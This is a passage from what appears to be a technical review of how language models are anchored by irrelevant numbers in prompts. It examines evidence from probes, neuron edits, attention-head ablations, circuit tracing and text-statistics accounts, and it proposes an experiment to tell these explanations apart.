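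In intermediate layers, 50 to 100 percent of the anchor probes' errors were between neighbouring values, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Shalankin infers from this that the models encode the anchors in order of size. The pattern may partly reflect what the numbers look like, since 6 and 8 are neighbours in this set and also have similar shapes.

How much the overlay changes a vector as a whole doesn't reliably predict how much it changes the score. In Gemma-3-4B, the vectors for an image with and without the overlay were nearly parallel from the first layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 would mean the same direction), but the anchor still changed the scores. A small change in the vector can still affect the score if it lies in a direction that later layers use.

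### Turning 17 into 15 without changing the first digit

An anchor could change the later digits of an estimate but not the first, and tests that examine only the first digit would miss this. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B to pick any number from 1 to 30 and edited a single MLP neuron in layer 29 just before the answer. For one wording of the prompt, this changed the answer from 17 to 15, leaving the first digit the same.

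The edit ended before the model processed that "1", so the text so far was identical in the two runs. The runs still differed in the keys and values that the model had stored for the position before the answer, and later attention heads use these. When Huang and Liu replaced all the affected keys and values with those from the other run, the second digit changed accordingly.

They also split the change in the probabilities of all 30 answers into two parts:

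total change = change between leading digits + change within leading digits

Each term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first compares the total probability of each leading digit before and after the edit. The second makes the same comparison for the individual answers that share a leading digit, then averages the results, weighting each digit by its probability after the edit. In the prompt where the answer changed, the probability of 17 fell from 60 to 49 percent and that of 15 rose from 40 to 51 percent. Almost every likely answer began with 1 before and after the edit, so nearly all the change was in the second term.

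Across 18 prompts, the first part made up 40.9 percent of the total change, so even a perfect account of the leading digits would leave more than half of the edit's effect unexplained. The same split could be useful for studying anchoring. If the anchor of 114 affected only the choice of first digit, a pelican estimate could become more likely to begin with 1, but the relative probabilities of 12 and 15 would stay the same.

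The edit generally favoured smaller numbers. In all 18 prompts, it made answers beginning with 2 less likely relative to those beginning with 1, and the number 17 less likely relative to 15. If the model represents numbers along a line by size, a shift towards the smaller end could produce this pattern, but so could separate effects on particular digits. Huang and Liu did not test whether the neuron encodes size, and they do not claim that the model has an internal representation of the complete number.

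The switch from 17 to 15 also depended on the two answers being close in probability before the edit, when 17 was only about one and a half times as likely as 15 in that prompt. In each of the other 17 prompts, one of these answers was at least 20 times as likely as the other, and the edit never changed the most likely answer. With another wording, a slightly stronger edit had a similar-sized effect on the second digit, but 17 had been so much more likely that it remained the answer.

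A further test comes closer to anchoring because it varies a number earlier in the prompt. Huang and Liu ran pairs of prompts that differed in this number, copied the neuron's value from the first run into the second, and measured how far the second run's output probabilities moved towards the first's, with 0 for no movement and 1 for a complete match. The average was 0.0007 in Qwen3-4B and 0.0014 for the corresponding neuron in Qwen3-8B. When they instead replaced the stored keys and values for the earlier number, the probabilities for the second digit moved 0.75 and 0.90 of the way.

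A neuron can strongly influence which number a model picks even if almost none of an earlier number's effect passes through it. The earlier number could still shift the model's internal estimate if the shift is spread over many neurons. Huang and Liu compared prompts with different instructions. Copying the neuron's value from one prompt to the other had no effect on average, but copying the whole vector at that layer moved the probabilities 42% of the way toward those of the other prompt in Qwen3-4B and 35% in Qwen3-8B.

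## Does attention carry the anchor from its tokens to the answer?

Only attention moves information between positions, so if the slot machine's 114 changes the estimate of a pelican's weight, attention heads must have carried some information from the anchor towards the answer. On the transport account, the heads copy the anchor's tokens. But they could instead carry the anchor's size, or just the fact that the prompt contains a number, and an MLP could then use that information to change the estimate. Evidence that attention is involved is therefore not enough to support the transport account.

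Attention can also carry the anchor to the answer indirectly. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied how a year in the prompt (the "temporal anchor") affects the facts a model recalls. One of the two routes it found runs through the tokens of the question's subject, and works only if the year comes before the subject. The slot machine also comes before the pelican, so heads could add information about 114 to the vector at "pelican" before the model recalls the weight. Attention would then carry the anchor, and the recalled weight itself would shift, so the transport and shifted representation accounts would both be partly right. However, the years in that study were relevant to the answers, and it did not test irrelevant numbers.

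### How shallow is "shallow" anchoring?

Huang and colleagues traced anchoring inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six comparative and four incidental questions, picked at random from those where the model's answers had counted as anchored. They used their noise-and-restore method to test the attention component and the MLP separately at selected tokens. In the comparative prompts, these tokens were the subject of the question (both times it was asked), the words "higher" and "lower", the first token of the anchor, and the first token of the model's reply to the comparison.

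Restoring "higher", "lower" or the anchor repaired some of the damage, but only before the middle layers. These tokens did not clearly matter more than the subject of the final question in the attention components, and they mattered less than it in the MLPs. The model's own "higher" or "lower" hardly mattered. In the incidental prompts, the anchor's tokens contributed less than the question's subject and rarely had an effect in later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow" and mainly happens while the model is combining neighbouring tokens into larger units of meaning.

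A simpler explanation for this pattern is that restoring the values at a position no longer helps once attention heads have copied the information elsewhere, much as Zhu and colleagues found in addition problems. In the last layer, restoring a value at the anchor's position can't affect the answer, because no later layer reads from that position.

The choice of positions also matters, because the attention output at the anchor's position holds what heads have brought there from earlier text. Heads that carry the anchor directly to the answer write their output at the end of the prompt, which was not one of the selected positions. It entered the results only through an average over many other tokens, which could easily hide a strong effect at a single position. So the experiment shows that the anchor's influence starts at the anchor's tokens in the early layers, as it must, but not what happens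 to that influence afterwards.

DoLa, one of the remedies that Huang and colleagues tried, loosely tests their own conclusion. It contrasts the predictions of an early layer with those of the final layer to make the model rely less on crude early associations. If anchoring were such an association, DoLa should reduce it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of comparative questions that counted as anchored was 38.3 percent without DoLa and either 36.7 or 38.3 percent with it, depending on which early layers were used. The share of incidental questions that counted as anchored rose from 29.0 to 38.9 percent.

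Models that reason in writing may also carry the anchor forward by repeating it in their own text, which gives attention heads a new copy closer to the answer. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor more often on questions where the model counted as anchored. This is only a correlation, and the model may mention the anchor because it is already relying on it.

### A circuit for nine answer letters

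Owusu and colleagues followed the anchor's influence through the whole network. They took 100 questions from a collection of human anchoring studies and put an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine before each one. In one question, the correct answer is 27 days, the low anchor is 15 and the high anchor is 49, and all three numbers are among the nine options. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. They rotated the options into four orders to limit the effect of any preference the models had for particular letters.

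Anchors lowered m, the correct option's logit minus the anchor option's, in all four models. In Qwen2.5-7B, a high anchor lowered m by 2.29 on average, which cuts the odds of the correct option against the anchor option to about a tenth of their previous value. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was 0.31, which cuts the odds to about three quarters.

To find the components responsible, the team treated each model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Patching every edge separately would take too long, so they estimated each effect from how much the signal differs between the control and anchored prompts and how steeply m responds to that signal. A more careful version averages this steepness over several points between the two prompts. The highest-ranked nodes or edges form a *circuit*.

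They then tested each circuit by giving it the values from the control prompt and giving everything outside it the values from the anchored prompt. The score is

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(anchored)] ÷ [m(control) − m(anchored)].

Suppose m is 3.0 in the control and 1.0 with the anchor. If m is 2.6 when the circuit keeps its control values, the faithfulness is (2.6 − 1.0) ÷ (3.0 − 1.0), or 0.8. This means that keeping those edges at their control values removed 80 percent of the anchor's effect on m.

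Circuits built from edges did much better than circuits built from nodes. The table gives the range of results over the four models and both anchor directions, with each result averaged over circuits of different sizes.

| How the effect was estimated | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| At a single point | 0.36–0.67 | 0.84–0.96 |
| Averaged between the two prompts | 0.60–0.71 | 0.92–0.97 |

A useless ranking would score about 0.25 on this scale, not 0. The two largest circuits tested were half the graph and the whole graph. The whole graph always scores 1, so the straight line between those two points adds 0.25 to the score even if all the smaller circuits score 0. Random sets of edges scored between 0.25 and 0.33, so the weakest node circuits were not far above chance.

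Choosing edges may work better than choosing whole heads because one head can send the anchor's influence to one place and something unrelated to another, and choosing the whole head can't separate the two. Owusu and colleagues conclude that anchoring depends more on pathways between components than on a few biased components. These pathways still include many connections. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so 5 percent of its edges is roughly 80,000.

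Connections between attention heads and MLPs make up 4 to 5 percent of all edges, but about 30 percent of the top edges in the Qwen models and nearly 20 percent in the Llama models. This doesn't rule out that heads simply copy the anchor to the answer, because the multiple-choice format requires extra steps even for copying. The model has to find the option that matches the number and then give its letter. Owusu and colleagues point out that the type of connection doesn't show what the MLPs contribute.

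In the Llama models, the most important edges in these pathways mostly start in early layers, which fits what Huang and colleagues found in the same family. In the Qwen models, they start mainly in the middle and late layers, so anchoring isn't always an early-layer effect.

### Shared edges and shared effects

The circuits for low and high anchors, each containing 5 percent of the edges, share about two thirds of their edges. Two random sets of that size would share about 5 percent. A circuit found with low anchors also works for high anchors, and vice versa, with scores of 0.93 to 0.98 on the scale in the table.

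This suggests a common pathway, but part of it may respond only to the presence of a number. Both kinds of anchored prompt have a number where the control has a string of X's, so an edge that responds to any number there could rank highly in both circuits without carrying information about whether the number was 15 or 49.

Instruction tuning changes the pathways in ways that counting shared edges misses. The base and tuned versions of a model share 64 to 66 percent of their top edges, almost as many as the circuits for low and high anchors share. But when Owusu and colleagues swapped the low-anchor circuits between versions, some worked far less well. In the base Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own circuit removed 92 percent of the anchor's effect, while the tuned version's circuit removed only 29 percent.

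The rankings themselves are rough. In the tuned Llama model, the circuit for low anchors removed 41 percent of the low anchor's effect, while the circuit for high anchors removed 81 percent of that same effect, so the method hasn't found the best edges for low anchors. Other swaps overshot, and one pushed m 86 percent further than the control value.

### Why the metric can't separate size from text

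The measure m falls if the anchor shifts an internal quantity or if the model merely matches the anchor's text to one of the options. For example, suppose the options in the 27-day question are 15, 19, 23, 27, 31, 36, 40, 45 and 49, and the slot machine shows 49.

On the shifted representation account, the model's internal estimate rises, which makes 27 less likely and all the options above it, including 49, more likely. On the transport account, a head might carry "49" forward and raise the logit of the matching option's letter. That would make 49 more likely without specifically favoring 31 or 36. On both accounts, the logit of 27 falls relative to that of 49, and m could fall by the same amount.

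Owusu and colleagues checked whether m tracks the model's average answer, weighted by the probability of each option, and found correlations from 0.18 to 0.75. But this check can't distinguish between the explanations either, because the average rises whether the extra probability goes to 49 alone or to several higher numbers. The explanations make different predictions about the options between 27 and 49, which m leaves out.

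One of the team's side experiments, which varied the number of options from two to nine, suggests that text matching does not fully explain anchoring. With two options, presumably the anchors themselves, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers moved away from the number on the slot machine, although simple matching should have been easiest there. A low anchor raised its average answer by about 11 percent of the range between the options, and a high one lowered it by 42 percent. Its answers moved in the expected direction after both anchors on only 2 percent of questions, compared with 66 percent when there were nine options. The answers of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, however, moved as expected on 87 percent of questions even with two options.

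### Ten heads in a price negotiation

A more direct way to test the role of attention is to switch off the heads that seem to carry the anchor. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMにおけるアンカリング効果の機械論的理解と軽減* (a Japanese paper on understanding and reducing anchoring in language models), did this in simulated price negotiations. Two copies of Qwen2.5-32B played a buyer and a seller. The buyer had a target price and a maximum price, and its result was scored as

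score = (maximum price − price paid) ÷ (maximum price − target price).

If a buyer has a target of $80 and a maximum of $100, paying $80 scores 1 and paying $100 scores 0. A score of −0.55 means the buyer paid $111, which is $11 more than the maximum.

The team measured how much more attention each of the model's 2,560 heads gave to the seller's opening price than to the buyer's target. They compared this difference between ordinary prompts and prompts that warned the buyer that the seller would use anchoring. They called the ten heads where the difference fell most with the warning "anchoring heads". They then ran 130 new scenarios with the output of these heads cut to 1 percent of its normal strength.

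| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller told to use anchoring | Gap | Same seller, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −0.09 | −0.55 | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| Ten random heads suppressed | −0.10 | −0.56 | 0.46 | −0.35 |
| Ten anchoring heads suppressed | −0.03 | −0.42 | 0.39 | −0.26 |

Suppressing the anchoring heads raised the buyer's score against an anchoring seller from −0.55 to −0.42, while suppressing random heads had no effect. Takenami and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads cause anchoring. But the buyer also did slightly better against an ordinary seller, so the gap between the two sellers shrank only from 0.46 to 0.39. In the example above, the cost of anchoring to the buyer would fall from $9.20 to $7.80. Warning the buyer helped more than suppressing the heads did.

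An ordinary seller also names a price, so some of the buyer's improvement against ordinary sellers may come from reduced anchoring. The improvement could equally mean that the buyer had become a tougher negotiator in general. The team chose the number of heads and the strength of the suppression that gave the buyer the best score against an anchoring seller, and either reduced anchoring or tougher negotiating would improve that score.

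The change in the gap may also be due to chance. Individual scores had a spread of about 0.6. If that is a standard deviation and the four averages are independent, the standard error of the change is about 0.1, larger than the change of 0.07. The negotiations used the same scenarios in each condition, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one.

Even a larger effect would be weak evidence about slot machines. A buyer has good reason to attend to a seller's opening price, because it is useful information about what the seller might accept. Three of the ten heads are in the first few layers and the other seven are between layers 17 and 52 of 64, which is further evidence against a purely early effect.

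### What happens when heads are removed from vision-language models?

Much stronger results come from models that describe images. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked three models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models could count the objects correctly when asked directly, but they often described the false number of objects, especially when the picture showed more than four.

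The study removed each head's specific contribution by replacing its output with an average, then looked for heads whose removal made the model return to the true count. Removing the best 3 heads in Qwen2-VL and the best 10 in each of the other two models had a large effect:

| Model | Answers with the false number, before | After removing random heads | After removing the selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
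| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% | 38% | 1% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% | 55% | 3% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% | 58% | 10% |

Afterwards, the models gave the true count in 71 to 78 percent of cases, up from 31 to 46 percent. Their ability to count when asked directly hardly changed.

Some of the models' errors look like copying. The number always appeared as a digit in the prompts. Before the intervention, Janus-Pro used a digit in 44 percent of its answers, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Afterwards it used a digit in only 3 percent and usually wrote the number as a word. When the prompt named the wrong colour for an object, removing the same heads cut the resulting errors by 40 to 95 percent. So shifting a position on a number line can't be all these heads do, if they do it at all.

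This is good evidence that a few heads can pass a number from the prompt to the answer. But "describe the four waterlilies" presupposes that there are four, while the slot machine's number isn't presented as a fact about the pelican. The waterlily answers also repeat the false number exactly, whereas an anchored estimate often falls between the anchor and the unanchored answer.

The most influential head in each model is in the first layer. Heads there receive only the raw token vectors, before the model has computed an answer, so this head is more likely to prepare the number for later components than to carry it to the answer. The study also found no consistent pattern in what the heads attended to, so selecting heads by their attention weights, as Takenami and colleagues did, may be unreliable.

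In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) used a similar technique on two vision-language models. They removed one attention head at a time, testing 576 heads in one model and 784 in the other, and no single removal eliminated what they call anchoring. However, they use the word for a different effect, which doesn't require a number in the prompt. Their models had to estimate the slant of a dotted surface and kept giving the same few answers, such as 0 or 45 degrees, whatever the image showed.

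Their result therefore isn't evidence against anchoring heads in the sense used here. It also leaves open whether removing several heads together would have worked, since other heads can make up for the loss of one. Removing a head can evidently make a model either more or less dependent on a number in its prompt. Without head 19 in layer 5, the larger model began to answer −23, which appeared in the prompt as an example.

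### Tracing the answer back to words in the prompt

Attribution studies test which parts of the prompt affect the answer, without examining the model components in between. *Anchors in the Machine* divides each prompt into four fields: the scene, the comparison, the final question and the anchor. It removes the fields in every possible combination and measures how the log-probability of each answer changes. The anchor's *Banzhaf value* for an answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other three fields.

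In six small models, higher anchors generally led to higher estimates but did not always have higher Banzhaf values. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates usually rose while the anchor's average Banzhaf value fell.

This mismatch can arise because the study averages the Banzhaf values over all the answers from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose there are only two possible answers, 20 and 60 percent, and replacing a low anchor with a high one raises the anchor's Banzhaf value for 60 by 1 and lowers it for 20 by 1. The estimate rises, but the average Banzhaf value stays the same. If the high anchor instead makes both answers more likely compared with other text, the average rises, but the estimate may not change. The average therefore doesn't measure how far the anchor moves the estimate towards it, and the study makes no claim about internal mechanisms.

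*CBEval* used a related measure, the *Shapley value*, which also averages a word's effect over different combinations of the other words but weights the combinations differently. The model had to choose the number of jellybeans in a jar from four options, and the prompt included a friend's guess of 750. The model chose 800, and "750" had the second-highest Shapley value, behind the chosen option. The paper likens these values to a map of the model's attention but did not compare them with the attention itself. A head can attend strongly to a word and pass on little that affects the answer, so the two may not match.

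### Does an early anchor have a built-in advantage?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that anchoring is a mathematical consequence of *causal masking*, the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every token can therefore attend to the first one, but only the last token can attend to the last. They define a token's "positional privilege" as the total attention it receives from all positions across all layers.

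If attention is spread evenly, earlier tokens do have an advantage. In one layer with four tokens, the first receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, and the last receives 1/4. But Wu, Guo and Yiu claim that privilege always falls from one token to the next, even when attention is uneven. Their proof counts the extra attention an earlier token gets before the later one appears, and silently assumes that all subsequent tokens attend to both equally. A small example shows that this need not hold:

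| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from token 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Attention from token 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | – |
| Attention from token 3 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Total received | 1.15 | 1.75 | 0.10 |

These weights satisfy all the assumptions of the proof, but the second token receives more attention than the first. If the first token belongs to the slot machine and the second to the pelican, a model with causal masking can still attend mainly to the pelican.

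A second theorem states that the answer must contain some information about any anchor that comes before the question. The paper estimates at least 3.2 nats for a typical model (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit). That can't be a valid minimum for an experiment with one high and one low anchor. If the two are equally likely, even an answer that perfectly revealed which one the model had seen would contain only ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information about the anchor.

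The theorem would not establish anchoring even if the proof were sound. An answer that moves away from the anchor, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's did with two options, also contains information about the anchor. And the argument applies to every earlier word in the prompt, including "slot" and "machine", so it can't explain why an estimate moves towards a number.

The same paper's experiment is more informative. Wu, Guo and Yiu gave 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, contexts of eight sentences and moved the anchor from the first sentence to the last. Earlier anchors had larger effects. The best-fitting curve is based on the assumption that attention fades with distance, which on its own would favour an anchor close to the question. So the results support an advantage for early anchors in these prompts, but not the claim that causal masking makes it inevitable.

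Other theoretical work finds biases towards both early and late tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) shows that causal masking increasingly favours early tokens in deeper networks, because later tokens take in information from them and pass it on. Position encodings, which give attention heads information about how far apart tokens are, can partly offset this. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) proves, under its own assumptions, that encodings which favour recent tokens shift influence towards the end of the prompt. Which bias is stronger depends on the model and on what its heads have learned to attend to.

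The prompts in SynAnchors also put general instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant", before the slot machine. If position alone gave earlier tokens more influence on the answer, these instructions would influence it more than the 114.

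## Could anchoring reflect which numbers occur together in text?

Attention can carry the slot machine's 114 to the answer, but that doesn't explain why training would produce a model whose answer depends on it. The co-occurrence account offers a reason. Language models learn by predicting the next token in text, where nearby numbers often concern related quantities. A page of flats to let lists one rent after another, and a table of bird weights is unlikely to jump from 8 kg to 8,000. A model will predict such text better if it assigns higher probability to numbers similar to the last one. The same tendency could then shift its estimates when the earlier number is irrelevant.

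### A small Bayesian example

Suppose a model would put a pelican's weight at 8 kg, and the prompt has just mentioned 114. Two things determine how far the estimate should move. One is how unsure the model is about the weight, and the other is how much neighbouring numbers in text usually differ. Call these s and t, and measure both as standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. If both follow bell curves, Bayes' theorem gives the anchor a share of

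w = s² ÷ (s² + t²),

and the new estimate is 8^(1 − w) × 114^w, as on the logarithmic line earlier. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that neighbouring numbers typically differ by a factor of 10.

| The model's uncertainty about the weight | Anchor's share | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.1 | 0.2% | 8.04 kg |
| A factor of 2 | 8% | 10 kg |
| A factor of 10 | 50% | 30 kg |

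The earlier number moves an uncertain estimate a long way but hardly changes a confident one. It also has more effect when it is more relevant. If it were the weight of another large bird, the two numbers might typically differ by a factor of 2 instead of 10, and the anchor's share in the middle row would rise from 8 to 50 percent.

With bell curves, a more absurd anchor always shifts the estimate more, which is unrealistic. A better predictor would allow for the earlier number being unrelated to the question. It would treat an anchor of a million as almost certainly unrelated, and its estimate would stay near 8 kg. This could explain why the model in Bose's experiment sometimes rejected an implausibly small anchor.

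The example assumes that a model has learned how similar neighbouring numbers are, but text contains other regularities that could produce anchoring. A model may have learned only that recent tokens tend to come up again, so the slot machine would make 114 more likely but not 113. Or it may have been trained on descriptions of anchoring experiments and reproduce their results when a prompt resembles one.

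### How similar are neighbouring numbers?

A direct measurement would compare the ratios between neighbouring numbers in a large body of text with the ratios between randomly matched numbers. The closest existing measurement covers only years. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) counted how often words appear within 16 words of each other in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles. After correcting for how common each year is, they found that the rate at which two years appear together falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. The interval matters far more than the dates themselves, although the years of the two world wars deviate somewhat from this pattern.

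They also proved that such a pattern arranges the years along a smooth curve in word embeddings, simple models that learn one vector per word from these counts. They found a similar curve inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. So the statistics of text can be enough for a model to represent years in order.

Years are a favourable case, though, because historical writing tends to be chronological. Karkada and colleagues also deleted every numeral with a comma or a decimal point before counting, so their counts exclude figures like 2,500 fjords or 5.7 kg.

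In another experiment, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words, such as "ski" and "beach", go with particular seasons and carry enough information to reconstruct that order. In the same way, a model could learn that 110 and 120 are similar without reading them side by side. The number lines found inside models are therefore weak evidence that the models predict similar values for numbers near each other in text.

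*The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law* (Rinaldi and Marelli, 2020) has the same problem. It used word embeddings to compare how people use number words, and found that in many languages the similarity between two number words depends on the ratio between the numbers. But two words count as similar here if they occur in similar contexts, so that one could often replace the other. "Five" can replace "six" in most sentences about eggs, but this doesn't tell us how often a sentence with "five" is followed by one with "six".

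Taking size into account helps models predict numbers in text. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) tested older models on clinical and scientific writing and found that they predicted text much better when they handled numerals separately from words. Spreading probability smoothly over a range of values could also make the predicted numbers more accurate. These improvements may have little to do with the previous number, since a phrase like "heart rate" already narrows the range. The best sign that models use earlier numbers comes from Takagi and colleagues, who found that answers follow the average of the example answers in a prompt. Those examples, however, were relevant to the question.

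### Some numbers are simply more common

Models could also favour certain numbers because they occur often. Cacioli counted about 6 million mentions of the integers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to 1/n^0.773, which makes 10 about six times as common as 100. The leading digits came within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, by which a number begins with the digit d with probability

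log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

That is about 30 percent for 1 and less than 5 percent for 9.

*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar skew in the text used to train the OLMo 2 models, and tested whether models learn it. Six open models were given seven kinds of maths problem whose correct answers contained every digit equally often. The models wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits instead of 10 percent, and 8 and 9 appeared too rarely. When an answer was wrong, its first wrong digit was even more likely to be small.

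The frequencies of numbers in text can thus affect a model's answers, especially when it makes a mistake. But this preference is the same whether the slot machine shows 10 or 114, so it can't cause anchoring by itself. It also doesn't depend on information from earlier in the prompt, and Shao and colleagues traced it mainly to MLP neurons in the late layers. At most, it could make high anchors seem stronger, because if uncertain answers already lean towards small numbers, a high anchor is further from them and can move them more.

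### Training models on rearranged text

The clearest evidence that surrounding text shapes how models represent numbers comes from Fu and colleagues. They trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer several times on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, each time removing a different kind of information about numbers.

In one set of runs, they left the text unchanged but limited how many number tokens the model could attend to at once. In another run, they replaced the numbers in each text with a sequence of numbers taken in order from other documents. Successive numbers still resembled each other as much as in ordinary writing, but they no longer fitted the words around them. In the most drastic run, they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, which removed any connection to the words or the other numbers.

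They then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, scoring it from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

| Training condition | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 number tokens visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
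| Every number drawn at random | About 0 |

The spikes in the spectrum at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change, even the random draws, because they depend only on how often each number occurs. The changes weakened the readable digit code much more easily. A model that never saw two number tokens together still learned about half of it from the surrounding words, and seeing other numbers added most of the rest. Longer passages also helped, with the score rising from 40.6 when the model could see only two tokens at a time to 72.0 when it could see 64.

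Swapping numbers removes the link between numbers and words, but it also surrounds each number with words that belong to a different one, which could make learning harder. The low score for swapped numbers therefore doesn't show on its own that words matter more than neighbouring numbers.

The larger limitation for anchoring is that the score concerns the last digit, while the co-occurrence account is mainly about size. A model can encode last digits well without predicting that numbers near each other in text will be similarly large. Fu and colleagues also didn't ask any of these models for an estimate after an anchor. When they trained two of the models further on addition, the one first trained on ordinary text learned faster than the one first trained on random numbers. Co-occurrence can therefore affect how well a model works with numbers, but these results don't show that it causes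 anchoring.

### Do models just repeat recent numbers?

Writers repeat words, and a model can learn to predict this. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) measured the tendency in 1,024-token passages from English Wikipedia. The more often a word had already occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again.

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found a corresponding effect in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, which they call *contextual entrainment*. They asked, for example, what colour mangoes are on the inside, after an irrelevant sentence about Ottawa being the capital of Canada or after a single random word such as "Promotion". The models became more likely to answer "Ottawa" or "Promotion". *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the effect as

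log P(token | context and question) − log P(token | question),

and the hypothesis is that this difference is positive on average for every token in the context.

If numbers behave like these words, an irrelevant anchor could affect a model's estimate even if the model doesn't treat it as information about the pelican. This would also explain the effect that Kapetanovic and colleagues found with wrong category labels.

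The effect can be large in relative terms and still change few answers. Niu and colleagues report that the irrelevant tokens typically started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that these could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. If a model gives 114 kg a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the weight of a pelican, and the slot machine raises this to 1 in 1,000, the average estimate goes up by only about 0.1 kg and the median doesn't change.

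Repetition could matter much more if the anchor is a plausible answer. If a model already gives it a probability of 5 percent, a tenfold increase in its odds raises this to about 34 percent. The model would then sometimes copy the anchor and sometimes ignore it, which may explain some of the average anchoring indices in SynAnchors. Copying can't explain estimates that fall between the anchor and the unanchored answer, unless the model writes numbers digit by digit and repeats only the anchor's first digit.

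Model size is a further difficulty. According to *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, larger models are better at picking up the tendency to repeat. But in SynAnchors, the smallest models anchored on the largest share of questions. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because larger models also know more of the answers, which could hide a stronger tendency to repeat.

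### Have models memorised the famous experiments?

Tversky and Kahneman's question about African countries in the United Nations appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model could repeat the published estimates from memory. For this reason, *Anchors in the Machine* used the original question only as a check and left it out of the overall results.

The other questions had the same structure but were about different groups, such as Asian or French-speaking countries in the UN. With anchors of 10 and 65, the median difference across the six models was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment. Higher anchors still generally led to higher estimates when both anchors were raised in steps, from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90.

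Word-for-word recall can't explain these results, but looser memory still could. "The percentage of Asian countries in the UN" differs from the original by one word, and a model may have learned that estimates rise with the number on a wheel. The models were also small and are now old, and the study didn't examine what they had memorised.

Bose found that telling gpt-oss-120B about the study barely increased its anchoring, which is better evidence against imitation. Questions about fjords and pelicans are also less likely to trigger recall of a famous experiment. Such recall may inflate results on the classic questions, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of anchoring on other questions.

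### Numbers that the prompt calls random

The Bayesian example easily explains why relevant numbers have stronger effects and why confident models resist anchoring, even when they are wrong. It also fits the estimates for Bose's invented commodities, which were nearly equal to the anchor, because a model that knows nothing about a price has an extremely large s, which brings w close to 1.

Anchoring on random numbers is harder to explain this way. A good predictor of text should learn that a random-number generator's output is unrelated to the next quantity. In the formula, t would then be very large and w close to zero. This matches the small shifts in the newer models that Jhang tested, but not the result for Qwen3-8B, whose logarithmic index was 0.946.

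If neighbouring numbers typically differ by a factor of 10, an index of 0.946 would require Qwen3-8B's uncertainty about ordinary facts to be a factor of about 15,000, which is hard to believe. The required uncertainty falls to a more plausible factor of about 2 if the model treats the supposedly random number as a hint within a factor of about 1.2 of the answer. Qwen3-8B may therefore have learned that numbers in a question are usually informative, but not how to recognise the exceptions.

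*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this reading. When models were shown a sequence of flips from a biased coin, their predictions changed broadly as Bayes' theorem requires. The flips also had more influence than a statement about the coin's bias. In the same way, a number in the prompt might outweigh a statement that it is random. But a random number is not evidence about fjords, whereas flips are evidence about a coin, so it can be sensible to trust them over a description.

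Ordinary text may also contain few examples from which a model could learn the exception. People seldom report a random number and then estimate something unrelated, except in descriptions of anchoring experiments, where the estimates move towards the number.

The account's flexibility is also a weakness. Without measurements of how much neighbouring numbers differ in various kinds of text, one can choose a value of t to fit almost any anchoring index. The text a model learns from also can't be the only influence on anchoring. Owusu and colleagues note that in earlier behavioural work, anchoring also depended on post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

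## Which experiments could separate these explanations?

Most of the evidence so far fits more than one explanation, so a decisive experiment needs conditions in which the explanations predict different results. The experiment proposed below does not appear to have been run with an irrelevant anchor in any published study. Where a study has already used part of the design, usually on another task, the text names it.

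The experiment could start with Llama-3.1-8B, which encodes 114 as one token, and Qwen2.5-7B, which encodes it as three. Both would answer the pelican question after each of three versions of the slot-machine sentence: one with 114, one with a different number such as 14, and one with a string of X's that has as many tokens as 114, the control that Owusu and colleagues used. Comparing 114 with the X's would show the effect of including any number, and comparing 114 with 14 would show the effect of the particular number. The experiment would then have to be repeated with a hundred or so other questions, since the results for one question might not be typical.

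The measure would be

shift = average ln(estimate with anchor) − average ln(estimate in control).

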